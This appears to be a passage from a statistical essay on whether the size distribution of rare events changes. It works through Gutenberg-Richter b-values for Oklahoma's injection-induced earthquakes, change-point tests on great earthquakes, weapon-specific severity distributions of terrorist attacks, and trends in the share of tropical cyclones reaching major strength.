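From 1961 to 2008 Oklahoma had about two earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more, the size at which people often feel them. In 2015 it had 901, after oil companies had greatly increased the volume of salty wastewater they pumped deep underground. Once they cut the volume, the number fell, to 29 in 2021. The change in the event rate is obvious without a statistical test, but it is harder to tell whether the distribution of sizes changed too.

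### The Gutenberg-Richter law

The sizes of earthquakes in most regions follow the Gutenberg-Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or larger in a given region and period. The a-value sets the rate, and raising it by 1 multiplies the number of quakes at every magnitude by ten. The b-value sets the proportions of small and large quakes. When b is 1, quakes above magnitude 4 are a tenth as common as quakes above magnitude 3, and when b is 1.5, about a thirtieth. The review *b-Value Evaluation and Applications to Seismic Hazard Assessment* reports that b usually lies between 0.8 and 1.2 for natural earthquakes, and that values above 1.5 are common near unconventional gas wells.

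A change in rate is therefore a change in *a* alone, and a change in shape is a change in *b*. But *a* is the logarithm of the number of quakes above magnitude 0, so a change in *b* also changes *a*, even if the number of felt quakes stays the same. Counting quakes above a fixed magnitude, such as 3, avoids this problem.

Each extra unit of magnitude means about 32 times (10^1.5) as much energy, so the number of quakes that release more than energy E falls as E^(−2b/3). The tail exponent of energy, α = 2b/3, is 0.67 when b is 1 and 1 when b is 1.5. In both cases the mean energy is infinite unless something limits the largest quake, and a few quakes release most of the energy. Oklahoma's largest, a magnitude 5.8 quake near Pawnee in September 2016, released about as much energy as 16,000 quakes of magnitude 3. *Induced Seismicity in Oklahoma* reports that the number of felt quakes peaked in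 2015, but the total seismic moment, a measure of size roughly proportional to energy, peaked in 2016.

### The rise and fall in numbers

Oil wells in the region bring up about ten gallons of salt water with every gallon of oil. Companies injected the water into the Arbuckle Group, a permeable rock layer that lies directly on the crystalline basement. The added pressure spread down to old faults in the basement and reduced the friction that had kept them from slipping.

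| Year | Quakes of magnitude 3 or more | Of which magnitude 5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1961–2008 | about 2 a year | 0 |
| 2009 | 20 | 0 |
| 2010 | 41 | 0 |
| 2011 | 67 | 1 |
| 2012 | 35 | 0 |
| 2013 | 109 | 0 |
| 2014 | 579 | 0 |
| 2015 | 901 | 0 |
| 2016 | 619 | 3 |
| 2017 | 302 | 0 |
| 2018 | 195 | 0 |
| 2019 | 65 | 0 |
| 2020 | 39 | 0 |
| 2021 | 29 | 0 |

The counts for 2010 to 2014 come from *Patterns of Induced Seismicity in Central and Northwest Oklahoma*, and the rest come from *Oklahoma's coordinated response to more than a decade of elevated seismicity* (Murray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023). Other compilations differ by a few quakes. The rate has stayed low since. The Oklahoma Geological Survey's *Seismicity Bulletin* (2025) lists three quakes of magnitude 3 or more for September 2025.

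Better recording doesn't explain the rise. The state's network grew from about eight permanent seismographs to more than 100 stations, but the national catalogue has consistently reported quakes of magnitude 3 and above since 1973. If annual counts followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of two, the chance of 20 or more quakes in a year, as in 2009, would be less than one in a trillion. Aftershocks make real counts more variable than a Poisson distribution predicts, but not nearly enough to explain a rise from two a year to 901.

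The reasons for the fall are less clear. Oil prices dropped in 2014, and companies began to produce and inject less. From March 2015 the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state regulator, told operators to cement the bottoms of wells that came too close to the basement, and later capped injection rates. Disposal into the Arbuckle in the affected area fell by more than half. Murray and colleagues say nobody can separate the effects of the market, the shallower wells and the lower volumes, although they credit the coordinated action with the steady decline. A US Geological Survey (USGS) model suggests that without the shallower wells Oklahoma would have had more than four times as many quakes in 2024, according to KGOU's *Could Oklahoma be a model for reducing oil and gas-induced earthquakes?* (2024).

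Felt quakes dropped by 97 percent between 2015 and 2021, far more than injected volume did, so the rate per unit of exposure also fell if injected volume is the exposure. Langenbruch, Weingarten and Zoback (2018) found in *Physics-based forecasting of man-made earthquake hazards in Oklahoma and Kansas* that the chance of triggering a quake rose with the square of the rate at which pressure increased, which is one explanation for the steeper drop. Halving that rate would cut the number of quakes to a quarter. Their model still understated the decline. It forecast 190, 130 and 100 felt quakes for 2018, 2019 and 2020 if injection stayed constant, and Oklahoma had 195, 65 and 39, though the comparison is inexact because the forecasts also covered southern Kansas. Some of the decline might have happened without any intervention. *Growth and stabilization of induced seismicity rates during long-term,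 low-pressure fluid injection* describes quakes per unit of injected volume levelling off or falling at many sites, whether or not operators had taken action.

### Why more earthquakes bring larger ones

Oklahoma's earthquake catalogue lists one quake of magnitude 5 or more before 2009, in 1952, and four from 2009 to 2021. More frequent quakes make large ones more likely even if the distribution of magnitudes stays the same, so this increase does not by itself show a change in severity.

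Take N events from a power law with threshold u. The expected number above x is N(x/u)^(−α). The typical maximum is roughly the size at which this number equals one, so

typical maximum = u × N^(1/α)

With α = 2, as in one of the two lists of industrial accidents above, 100 times as many accidents would make the worst one ten times as deadly. For earthquakes the formula becomes M_max = M_c + (1/b) log₁₀ N, where N is the number of quakes above magnitude M_c. With b = 1, ten times as many quakes add one unit to the largest magnitude, or 32 times as much energy. In 90 percent of samples with b = 1, the actual maximum falls between 0.5 units below the formula's value and 1.3 units above it.

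Some seismologists thought injection also limited how large the earthquakes could be. McGarr (2015), in *Maximum Magnitudes for Fluid-Induced Earthquakes Revisited*, argues that the total volume injected before the largest quake limits its magnitude. Van der Elst, Page and colleagues (2016), in *Induced earthquake magnitudes are as large as (statistically) expected*, used the sites McGarr had compiled to test the alternative that injection determines how many quakes occur and chance determines how large each one is.

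The differences between the largest quake at each site and the maximum predicted from b and the number of earlier quakes followed the predicted distribution well (p = 0.55). If injected volume limited quake size, the largest quake should tend to come late in the sequence, whereas under chance it is equally likely to be any quake. It came in the second half in 13 of 22 cases, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.30). The fit improved (p = 0.68) after excluding four sites where operators had stopped injecting because of a large quake, since stopping then makes the largest quake come late. The number of quakes grew almost exactly in proportion to injected volume, with a best-fitting exponent of 0.96.

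The results don't rule out a ceiling on magnitude. By the study's estimate, the two models predict clearly different maxima only above about magnitude 6, or roughly 30 million cubic metres injected into one connected volume, and no site had reached that point. But a small site can still produce a large quake. The 2011 quake near Prague, Oklahoma, first measured at 5.6 and later revised to 5.7, came after only eight recorded quakes above magnitude 3.3.

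### Whether the size distribution changed

The table gives the estimates of b that bear on Oklahoma, with the tail exponent of energy that each implies.

| Source | Sample | b | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| van der Elst and colleagues | Median of injection sites | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| van der Elst and colleagues | Northern Oklahoma swarm, from 2013 | about 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Petersen and colleagues | Oklahoma and Kansas, 2016–2017, magnitude 2.7 and above | 1.48 ± 0.05 | 1.0 |
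| Vorobieva and colleagues | Oklahoma, 3.5 and above, little injection nearby | 1.0–1.2 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Vorobieva and colleagues | Oklahoma, 3.5 and above, heavy injection nearby | over 2 | over 1.3 |

The third row comes from *Modeled and observed magnitude-frequency distribution, Oklahoma-Kansas potential induced earthquake catalog, 2016-2017*, a USGS data release by Petersen, Mueller and colleagues (2018). Its b of 1.5 fits the yearly counts above, which add up to about 3,000 felt quakes from 2009 to 2021. Murray and colleagues count 95 quakes of magnitude 4 or more and four of magnitude 5 or more. The law predicts 95 and 3 with b = 1.5, but 300 and 30 with b = 1. The largest quake, Pawnee at magnitude 5.8, also fits b = 1.5, which gives a typical maximum of 5.3 for 3,000 quakes and a 90 percent range of 5.0 to 6.2. With b = 1, there would be only about a 1 percent chance of seeing nothing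 larger than 5.8.

A larger share of the quakes in the injection years were small than would be expected with a natural b of 1. That would be a shape change towards a lighter tail, but the evidence that b used to be lower in Oklahoma is weak. The yearly number of quakes rose about 115-fold for magnitude 3 and above, 77-fold for magnitude 4 and above, and 39-fold for magnitude 5 and above. If b had stayed the same, the three factors should be equal, and a rise in b would make them shrink with magnitude, as they do here. However, the last two factors rest on only 12 quakes and one quake, respectively, between 1882 and 2008.

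There is no clear sign that b changed as the earthquake rate fell. Langenbruch and colleagues count 31 quakes of magnitude 4 or more among 943 felt quakes in Oklahoma and southern Kansas in 2015, and 6 among 294 in 2017. That is a fall from 3.3 to 2.0 percent, which chance could easily produce. Their estimates of b at different dates from December 2014 to December 2017 also agreed within the uncertainty. But each estimate used all the quakes up to its date, so the later estimates include most of the earlier data and would shift only slowly if b changed.

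Vorobieva, Shebalin and Narteau (2020), in *Condition of Occurrence of Large Man-made Earthquakes*, compared places instead. For each quake they added up the water injected nearby in the previous year, giving less weight to distant wells. Between magnitudes 2.7 and 3.4, b was much the same everywhere. Above 3.5 it rose with injected volume, with a slope of 0.21. When they shuffled the magnitudes among the quakes 1,000 times, the slopes centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.066, less than a third of the real slope. All four quakes of magnitude 5 or more occurred where the volume was in the lowest fifth, and they put the probability of this at 0.0016.

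These two findings overlap because the four largest quakes contribute to the low b in places with little injection. The probability of 0.0016 is also too small if the cutoff of a fifth was chosen after the quakes' positions were known. Each estimate of b above magnitude 3.5 used 50 quakes, so its standard error is about 14 percent. Langenbruch and colleagues used a single b for the whole region because they thought local values were likely to be artefacts.

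The disagreement matters most for very large quakes. Suppose that, of 1,000 quakes above magnitude 3.5, half come from a population with b = 1.1 and half from one with b = 2. Together they should include about 0.9 quakes above magnitude 6, almost all from the first population. A single b of 1.5 predicts 0.18. If Vorobieva and colleagues are right, a statewide b can fit the felt quakes well and still understate the expected number of disastrous ones by a factor of five.

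### When better recording looks like a change in b

The usual estimate of b is 0.434 divided by the difference between the mean and minimum magnitudes. It is the Hill estimator written for base-10 logarithms, and it assumes the catalogue contains every quake above the minimum.

Suppose the true b is always 1 and an analyst counts quakes from magnitude 2.4. At first the network records only half of the quakes between 2.4 and 3.0. The missing small quakes raise the mean magnitude, so the estimate of b is 0.78. New stations then catch all of them, and the estimate rises to 1. Better recording looks like a shift towards smaller events, as it did with the incomplete accident list above.

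Oklahoma's recent bulletins show how much missing small quakes can lower the estimate of b. In September 2025 the Oklahoma Geological Survey listed 396 quakes of magnitude 1 or more and 216 between 0 and 1. The Gutenberg-Richter law with b = 1 predicts about 3,600 in the lower band. Estimating b from the counts above 0 and above 1 would give about 0.2. Murray and colleagues estimate that the state's catalogue has been complete down to magnitude 2.2 since mid-2014, and *Seismicity Rates in Oklahoma* gives 2.4 for 2014.

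The remedy is again to count only earthquakes above a minimum magnitude for which the records of both periods are complete. Even then, a change in how seismologists calculate magnitudes can mislead. Adding 0.1 to every magnitude multiplies every estimated energy by the same factor, and with b = 1 it raises the count above any fixed magnitude by 26 percent. Petersen and colleagues found that their estimate of b depended on the minimum magnitude they chose, perhaps because of the formulas that convert local magnitudes to moment magnitudes. Statistical methods may account for a significant part of the spread in published b-values at injection sites, according to *Connecting Microseismicity to Lithology via a Model of Slip Avalanches* (2026).

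### The great earthquakes after 2004

A run of very large earthquakes began with the magnitude 9.1 quake off Sumatra in December 2004 and included quakes in Chile in 2010 and Japan in 2011. Some seismologists suspected that the global rate had risen. Touati, Naylor and Main (2016) tested this idea against a constant rate in *Detection of change points in underlying earthquake rates*.

Two general tests did badly on simulated records of 1,000 events whose rate changed halfway through. Even when the rate doubled, the runs test, which looks for strings of unusually long or short waits between events, rejected a constant rate in only about 55 percent of records. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, applied to the waiting times, did so in only about 30 percent. Methods that explicitly fit a change point did much better. Aftershocks made changes harder to detect.

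For the real record, they used quakes from 1918 to October 2014 above four magnitude thresholds (7, 7.5, 8 and 8.5), with and without aftershocks. They removed aftershocks from a list of quakes down to magnitude 5 and then applied the thresholds, because small quakes often link two large ones. This removed 179 quakes of magnitude 7 or more, compared with 94 when they applied the threshold first.

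The best-fitting change was an increase in every case, but its date varied by more than ten years between data sets. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predict the data on average over their possible parameters, weakly favoured a change in only one case of eight. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, also favoured a change in only one case, quakes above magnitude 7 with aftershocks included. A simple comparison of the rates before and after the best-fitting date found a significant change in most cases, but it didn't account for the date having been chosen to fit the data. After correcting for that choice, none of the clusters that could be tested was significant.

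One of their examples shows how much it matters whether a cluster was found by searching the catalogue. Suppose quakes normally come once a day and 70 occur in 50 days. In a catalogue with a few hundred days of history, this would be a significant rise in a before-and-after comparison. In a long enough catalogue, a cluster like that is almost certain to appear somewhere by chance. The same caution applies to Oklahoma in 2016. Suppose each of the four big quakes had fallen in a year at random, with probability proportional to that year's number of felt quakes. The chance of at least three landing in 2016 would be about 3 percent, but the chance of at least three landing in any one year would be about 14 percent.

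Touati and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of an increase, and that any change must be small. This is convincing for magnitude 7 and above, where they had more than 1,000 quakes, but much less so for the largest quakes. By the earlier calculation for rate changes, an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling requires about 25 events before the change and 50 after it, and the catalogue has far fewer than that above magnitude 8.5. If only those quakes became more frequent while the number above magnitude 7 stayed steady, the shape of the distribution would change, and a century of records could easily fail to show it.

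## Terrorist attacks: frequency, deadliness and choice of weapon

Terrorist groups attack more often as they gain experience, but on average their attacks do not become deadlier, and the severity distribution stays about the same. Across all attacks worldwide, if attackers switch to a weapon with a different severity distribution, the proportions of small and very large attacks can change even when the number of attacks doesn't.

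### How groups change with experience

Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied 910 groups that carried out 10,335 attacks between 1968 and 2008. The data came from the database of the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT) in the United States. They numbered each group's attacks in order, counting attacks on the same day as one, and measured the delay between attack number k and the next. In their model the delays have a log-normal distribution, and the typical delay falls as the group gains experience:

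typical delay ≈ c × k^(−β)

Here c is the typical delay after the first attack. If β is 0, experience makes no difference, and if β is 1, a group's attack rate is proportional to the number of attacks it has already made. The estimated β was 1.0 ± 0.1 for all attacks and 1.1 ± 0.2 for deadly ones. The median delay was 124 days after the first attack, 35 after the twelfth and 21 after the twenty-fifth.

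These medians fall more slowly than β = 1 implies, since a twelfth of 124 days is about 10. Part of the gap arises because one day is the shortest delay the data can contain. Allowing for that, the fitted model still predicts about 20 days after the twelfth attack and 12 after the twenty-fifth.

Clauset and Gleditsch explain the acceleration by group size. Each attack needs people to plan it, so one cell can carry out only a limited number of attacks a year. Attacks attract recruits, who form new cells that work in parallel. If every attack adds the same number of cells, the attack rate after k attacks is roughly proportional to k, which gives β = 1. They checked this explanation against expert estimates of size for 80 groups with at least two deadly attacks from 1998 to 2005. The larger groups had made more attacks, with shorter delays between them. But there was only one estimate per group,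 the largest size it had reached, so the check doesn't show that groups grew because they attacked.

Selection may also explain part of the acceleration. Only 23 percent of the groups carried out more than ten attacks, and a group that attacks quickly from the start is more likely to be among them. Even if every group kept a constant rate, the delays between later attacks would be shorter on average because they would come mostly from fast groups.

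Severity showed no such trend. The correlation between deaths per attack and experience was −0.024 (p = 0.17). These figures imply a sample of about 3,300 attacks, enough to detect a correlation of 0.05, so the study is unlikely to have missed a strong trend. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 ± 0.9 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups with more than 100 previous attacks killed 5.1 ± 0.6. Larger groups also did not have a deadlier worst attack, after adjusting for the number of attacks and the delays between them. The adjustment matters because groups that attack more often tend to have a deadlier worst attack by chance alone, as with Oklahoma's earthquakes. With the worldwide tail exponent of about 1.4, ten times as many attacks make the typical worst one about five times as deadly.

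Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues (2014), in *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, used a different source, the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), for 1970 to 2011. They defined a big attack as one that killed at least 21 people. Such attacks were 3.5 percent of the total and caused half the deaths. The researchers examined 10,285 smaller attacks that 68 groups carried out between one big attack and the next. Deaths per attack fell at first and then rose as the next big attack approached. There was no trend among the 291 groups that never carried out a big attack.

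The rise in deaths per attack is small. The fitted curve drops by about a third of one death by the middle of the run, then returns to almost exactly its starting level. Martens and colleagues also merged attacks by a group on the same day, and they acknowledge that this could make more frequent attacks look like deadlier ones. A second model measured how strongly events bunch together before a big attack, with values below 1 meaning more bunching. The value was 0.910 for attacks and 0.906 when each death counted as an additional event, so counting deaths barely increased the bunching. Most of what this model detects is therefore a rise in frequency.

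### Deaths per attack worldwide

The finding that severity does not depend on experience fits earlier work on the worldwide record. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed 9,101 deadly attacks from 1968 to June 2006. For the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths, they estimated a density exponent of 2.38 ± 0.06, equivalent to a tail exponent α of 1.38.

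They also proposed a simple mechanism that could produce a power law. Suppose the possible death toll of a planned attack grows exponentially with planning time, at rate g, while the chance that the plot survives that long falls exponentially, at rate d. An attack can kill more than x people only if planning lasts at least a time proportional to log x, and the chance of that is proportional to x^(−d/g). The tail exponent is therefore d/g, and neither rate has to depend on the size of the group. Clauset and Gleditsch consider this one of two explanations that their results don't rule out. The results count against models in which a group's size limits how many people it can kill.

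Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, give a clear example of a change in how often attacks happen. The number of deadly attacks in the MIPT database rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed close to 8 percent. With only 180 attacks, chance alone could put that share between about 4 and 12 percent, so the years with few attacks are weak evidence that it was constant.

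The 2007 study concluded instead that small attacks had multiplied while severe ones were about as frequent as before. The average gap between severe attacks was 6.9 days from 1977 to 1997 and 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006. But Clauset and colleagues re-estimated the threshold for "severe" in every two-year window, and it rose in the later years. If the number of attacks above a rising threshold stays the same, the number above any fixed threshold must be increasing.

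The estimates of α also jumped, from about 1.0 before 1998 to about 1.5 afterwards. The likely cause is a change in the database, which covered mainly international attacks until 1997 and then added domestic ones. International attacks have a heavier tail, with α about 0.9, so adding many domestic attacks changed the shape of the combined distribution, although no type of attack had become less deadly.

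### The mixture argument

In the earlier accident example, a tripling of chemical accidents changed both the rate and the shape of the pooled record. A switch between weapons can change the shape alone. Suppose attackers use only guns and bombs, and a fraction p of attacks use bombs. The exceedance rate at x is the total event rate multiplied by a weighted average:

exceedance rate at x = λ × [(1 − p) × (chance that a gun attack exceeds x) + p × (chance that a bomb attack exceeds x)]

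If p changes and λ doesn't, the exceedance rate changes at every size above the threshold where the two chances differ.

In an invented example, 100 attacks a year kill at least one person. For each weapon, the number of deaths per attack follows a power law starting at one death, with a tail exponent of 2 for guns and 1 for bombs. At first 10 of the 100 attacks use bombs and the rest use guns, and later 50 use bombs.

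| Deaths | Attacks per year above this size, 10 with bombs | Attacks per year above this size, 50 with bombs | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 10 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 times |
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.505 | 4.6 times |
| 1,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0501 | 5.0 times |

Almost all of the deadliest attacks are bombings, so the rate of such attacks rises by nearly the same factor as the number of bombings. An analyst who fitted one power law to each period would estimate that α had fallen from 1.8 to 1.3, although neither weapon has become deadlier.

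Detecting this change from the pooled severities would take about 190 attacks in each period, at 80 percent power. Comparing the weapons used would take about 20, because every attack provides evidence about the mix of weapons, however few people it kills. The same reasoning applies to any switch to a deadlier method, including one that AI assistance made easier.

### Whether severity differs by weapon

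The argument matters only if real weapons have different severity distributions. Clauset and colleagues estimated an exponent for each weapon type from total casualties (deaths plus injuries), so the values don't apply directly to deaths. The table gives their estimates as tail exponents.

| Weapon | Attacks with casualties | Threshold (casualties) | Attacks above threshold | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
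| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1 | 19 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| Fire | 133 | 2 | 85 | 0.9 ± 0.1 |
| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 5 | 189 | 1.17 ± 0.09 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 5 | 744 | 1.37 ± 0.05 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 49 | 412 | 1.52 ± 0.07 |
| Knives | 254 | 3 | 52 | 1.6 ± 0.2 |

Explosives, firearms and knives account for 89 percent of the attacks, and their exponents are too close to tell apart. If all three had the same exponent, chance would produce differences this large about 15 percent of the time. The exponents for fire and for chemical or biological weapons are each about four standard errors below the one for firearms. But their thresholds are only one or two casualties, so those estimates mostly reflect small attacks.

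The sarin attack in Tokyo accounts for 5,012 of the 5,208 casualties in the chemical and biological group, though Clauset and colleagues note that 5,012 is too high. Without that attack, the average drops from 274 casualties to 11. The exponent, which is estimated from the logarithms of the severities, would rise only from about 0.5 to 0.6. The heavy tail is therefore not just an artefact of Tokyo, but the 18 remaining attacks are little evidence of how often a very large one should happen.

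The exponents also don't fully describe how weapons differ. Explosives have a thinner tail than firearms, yet by these fits an explosive attack is about 12 times as likely as a firearm attack to cause 50 casualties, and 8 times as likely to cause 500. If a tenth of all attacks moved from firearms to explosives while the total stayed the same, the rate of attacks with more than 500 casualties would rise by about 15 percent. Detecting that rise from counts would require more than 700 such attacks before the switch and more than 800 after it, but the fits imply about 16 in the whole 38-year record.

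Counting only deaths, Clauset and Woodard estimated, for each type of weapon, the chance of at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 as deadly as the 11 September 2001 attack on New York. They excluded that attack from the data before fitting the curves.

| Weapon | Estimated chance | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explosives | 37% | 17–77% |
| Fire | 14% | 1–34% |
| Firearms | 12% | 2–32% |
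| Other or unknown | 6% | 0–24% |
| Chemical or biological | 2% | 0–9% |
| Knives | 1% | 0.1–2% |

Fitting each weapon type separately gave a 56 percent chance of at least one such attack by any weapon, compared with 30 to 35 percent from a single power law for all attacks. The intervals for individual weapon types are so wide that they give little basis for ranking fire and firearms. Chemical and biological attacks have the heaviest tail in the 2007 table but a small total risk, because they are rare.

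Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, doubted the estimate for explosives, the most common weapon. The 40 to 50 deadliest bombings deviated from the fitted line, so he fitted a second power law to the 43 attacks with more than 80 deaths. This lowered the estimated chance of a bombing on the scale of 11 September from 37 percent to about 4 percent. The evidence for the second power law is modest (p = 0.07), and weaker still because he chose the 80-death threshold by looking at the plot. He also warned that so few attacks might not be enough to estimate a tail.

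Mohler raised a further problem with treating all weapons alike. With the pooled exponent, one record in twenty should contain an attack that kills more than 12,000 people. He asked whether a knife or a gun could do that. If not, each weapon's distribution must have an upper limit, and extrapolating a power law beyond it overstates the risk.

### What other data add

The choice of database affects the exponent about as much as the choice of weapon. When Clauset and Woodard repeated their analysis on 38,255 deadly attacks in the GTD, they got a tail exponent of 1.91 ± 0.22, compared with 1.4 ± 0.1 from the MIPT data. The GTD fit covered only attacks with at least 39 deaths and matched the data poorly, perhaps because compilers often record round numbers such as 100. Many resampled GTD records gave an exponent near 1.4.

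Newer studies support a heavy tail in many places but provide less evidence about differences between weapons. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports power laws for deaths per attack within single cities, using GTD attacks from 2002 to 2014. In *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021), which uses GTD data up to 2018, the casualty distributions of the deadliest countries look similar and heavy-tailed. According to the paper, many countries may have understated casualties, especially before 2000. If so, better reporting would look like a rise in severity.

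The weapon mix may not have shifted enough to matter much. According to *The Tendency of Terrorist Organizations to Explosive Attacks*, bombings and explosions were the most common type of attack in every year from 1970 to 2017 and made up 49 percent of all attacks in the Global Terrorism Database (88,255 of 181,691).

Terrorist groups, like weapons, can differ in how deadly they are. Yang, Pah and Uzzi (2019), in *Quantifying the future lethality of terror organizations*, found that a group's first 10 to 20 attacks explain about 60 percent as much of the variation in its future lethality as its complete record does. If some groups are persistently deadlier than others, a change in which groups are active can alter the shape of the severity distribution for all groups combined, even if no group becomes deadlier with practice.

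The mixture argument also assumes that each weapon's severity distribution stays fixed, but the distribution for explosives may have changed. The threshold above which bombings follow a power law was between 2 and 20 casualties in the three decades from 1968, and 49 in the period after 1998. Clauset and colleagues suggest that better explosives may be responsible, although domestic attacks were added to the data in 1998, which probably contributed. Bombings are also a mixture of two kinds, with suicide bombings causing 41 casualties on average and other bombings 14. An analyst who tracked only the share of attacks that used explosives would miss a shift from one kind to the other.

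## Tropical cyclones: the number of storms and the share that become intense

Tropical cyclones are the best-measured case in which events may have become more severe while their number stayed about the same. These rotating storms form over warm ocean, and people call the strong ones hurricanes, typhoons or cyclones depending on where they occur. Forecasters name a storm when its sustained winds reach 34 knots. A storm reaches hurricane strength at 64 knots (119 km/h), which is category 1 on the five-step Saffir-Simpson scale, and counts as major at 96 knots (178 km/h), which is category 3.

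### The yearly number of storms

About 80 to 90 tropical cyclones form worldwide each year. Tsinghua University's Department of Earth System Science describes that number as fairly stable over recent decades, and the Hong Kong Observatory also finds no significant trend. The number may have been less steady before satellite observations began. NOAA describes a reconstruction in which the annual number fell by about 13 percent over the twentieth century.

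The trend depends on the threshold, as it did with the accident lists. *Trends in Global Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Klotzbach, Wood and colleagues, 2022) covers 1990 to 2021, when satellite coverage was largely consistent. The number of named storms rose slightly, but so did the detection of storms lasting two days or less. Without those short storms, the number fell by about two a decade, and neither trend was significant. The number of storms reaching hurricane strength fell significantly, mostly in the western North Pacific, while the number of major hurricanes hardly changed.

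### A share in which the number of storms cancels

Kossin, Knapp and colleagues (2020), in *Global increase in major tropical cyclone exceedance probability*, took a wind-speed estimate for each storm every six hours, called a fix, and calculated the share of hurricane-strength fixes that were at major strength. This applies the earlier test on the share of events above a second threshold to fixes, using thresholds of 64 and 96 knots, so the result does not depend directly on the number of storms. A storm that the satellites missed also barely affects the share, because its fixes are absent from both the hurricane-strength and major-strength totals.

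From 1979–1997 to 1998–2017 the share rose from 34.0 to 37.3 percent, or about 5 percent per decade (95 percent interval 0.4 to 11 percent). These figures come from Kossin and colleagues' *Correction*, published six months after the paper. The paper originally reported 27 and 31 percent, or 8 percent per decade, because its code shifted the wind thresholds by mistake. A separate trend test on three-year averages, which the mistake did not affect, gave a rise of 6 percent per decade (p = 0.02).

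The significance of the difference between the two halves depends on how many independent observations each storm counts as. Successive fixes of one storm are similar, so Kossin and colleagues divided the sample sizes by three, which treats fixes 18 hours apart as independent. This makes the difference between the halves about 2.6 standard errors. An analysis of agency records by the news agency AFP, reprinted by Space Daily (2024), gives an average of 47 storms a year since 1980, apparently counting only those that reach hurricane strength. If each of those storms counted only once, the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors. The test on three-year averages avoids this problem because it uses the actual scatter between periods.

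Counting each storm once, at its peak, greatly weakens the test. Detecting a rise from 34 to 37 percent in the share of storms that become intense, with 80 percent power, would take about 3,400 storms, or some 70 years of data, both before and after the change. It is therefore unsurprising that *Basin-Specific Changes and Intensity of Tropical Cyclones* (Welch, 2026) found no significant worldwide trend when it counted storms this way.

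In 2008, James Elsner, Kossin and Thomas Jagger had used peak winds, but they tested the quantiles of the distribution instead of the share of storms that become intense. From 1981 to 2006, the quantiles above about the 70th percentile rose, by up to 0.3 metres per second a year (standard error 0.09) for the strongest storms. According to the American Meteorological Society's blog, Elsner found in a follow-up study that the strongest storms became a further 3.5 to 4.5 percent more intense during 2007–2019.

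### A uniform satellite record

Most earlier studies used best-track data, the wind speeds that forecast agencies settle on after each season. Forecasters estimate most of these from satellite images by judging the cloud pattern and the eye. As the images became sharper, forecasters could recognise more of the intense storms, so a trend could appear in the data without any change in the weather.

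According to *Variability of North Atlantic hurricanes* (2012), Webster and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of hurricanes in categories 4 and 5 had risen from under 20 percent in the early 1970s to about 35 percent after 2000. William Gray, a hurricane researcher, objected that wind estimates were often too poor to separate category 3 from the categories above it. In *Comments by William M. Gray (Colorado State University)*, he instead compared all major hurricanes (category 3 and above) and found 232 in 1985–1994 and 256 in 1995–2004. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

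To remove the effect of better instruments, Kossin and colleagues degraded the newer satellite images to match the older ones. They reduced the record to one image every three hours at a resolution of 8 kilometres, and recalibrated the brightness readings. They also discarded data from satellites stationed near 60°E, over the Indian Ocean, because no satellite had covered that area before 1998 and the new viewing angle would have created a break in the record. A computer program then estimated every wind speed by the same rules, without a forecaster's judgement, producing about 225,000 estimates for some 4,000 storms.

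In best-track data for the same years, the major share rose from 29.0 to 34.6 percent, or 10 percent per decade. That is twice the rate in the uniform record, so roughly half of the best-track trend probably came from better observation. As a check, Kossin and colleagues counted how often the program detected an eye in the clouds, which depends little on any remaining differences between satellites, and found that eyes also became more common.

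The uniform record is less accurate for individual storms, and the share that become intense depends on the version. For the earlier decades, the share is about 43 percent in the version Welch used and 34 percent in the old one. Welch attributes most of this gap to the cutoffs, because the old version rounded winds to multiples of 5 knots and so in effect used 65 and 100 knots instead of 64 and 96. The gap is larger than the trend, so comparing an early share from the old version with a late share from Welch's version would produce a large false increase.

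### Which categories changed

The share of major fixes can rise because strong storms become more common or because weak ones become rarer. Jewson and Lewis (2020), in *Statistical Decomposition of the Recent Increase in the Intensity of Tropical Storms*, found that the decline in category 1 fixes accounted for 76 percent of the trend up to 2017. The number of major fixes had no significant trend (p = 0.79), so the share rose without a clear increase in the exceedance rate at major strength, which is what matters to someone preparing for a major hurricane.

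The findings changed when Welch (2026) extended the record to 2023 in *Genuine Increases in Tropical Cyclone Intensities*. The table shows how the yearly number of fixes changed from the first half of each period to the second.

| Category | Wind (knots) | 1979–2017 | 1979–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64–82 | −17% | −15% |
| 2 | 83–95 | −3% | +5% |
| 3 | 96–112 | −2% | +9% |
| 4 | 113–136 | −1% | +17% |
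| 5 | 137 or more | −25% | −14% |
| All | 64 or more | −9% | −1% |

Over the longer period, the share of hurricane-strength fixes that were major rose from 42.7 to 47.3 percent, with a trend of 2.0 percentage points per decade (p = 0.010). The total number of hurricane-strength fixes stayed about the same, while the numbers in categories 3 and 4 both increased. These increases are probably a little overstated, because Welch divided the early totals by all 22 years, but the original record had no eastern-hemisphere images for 1980. If the new version has the same gap, the early yearly numbers are about 3 percent too low.

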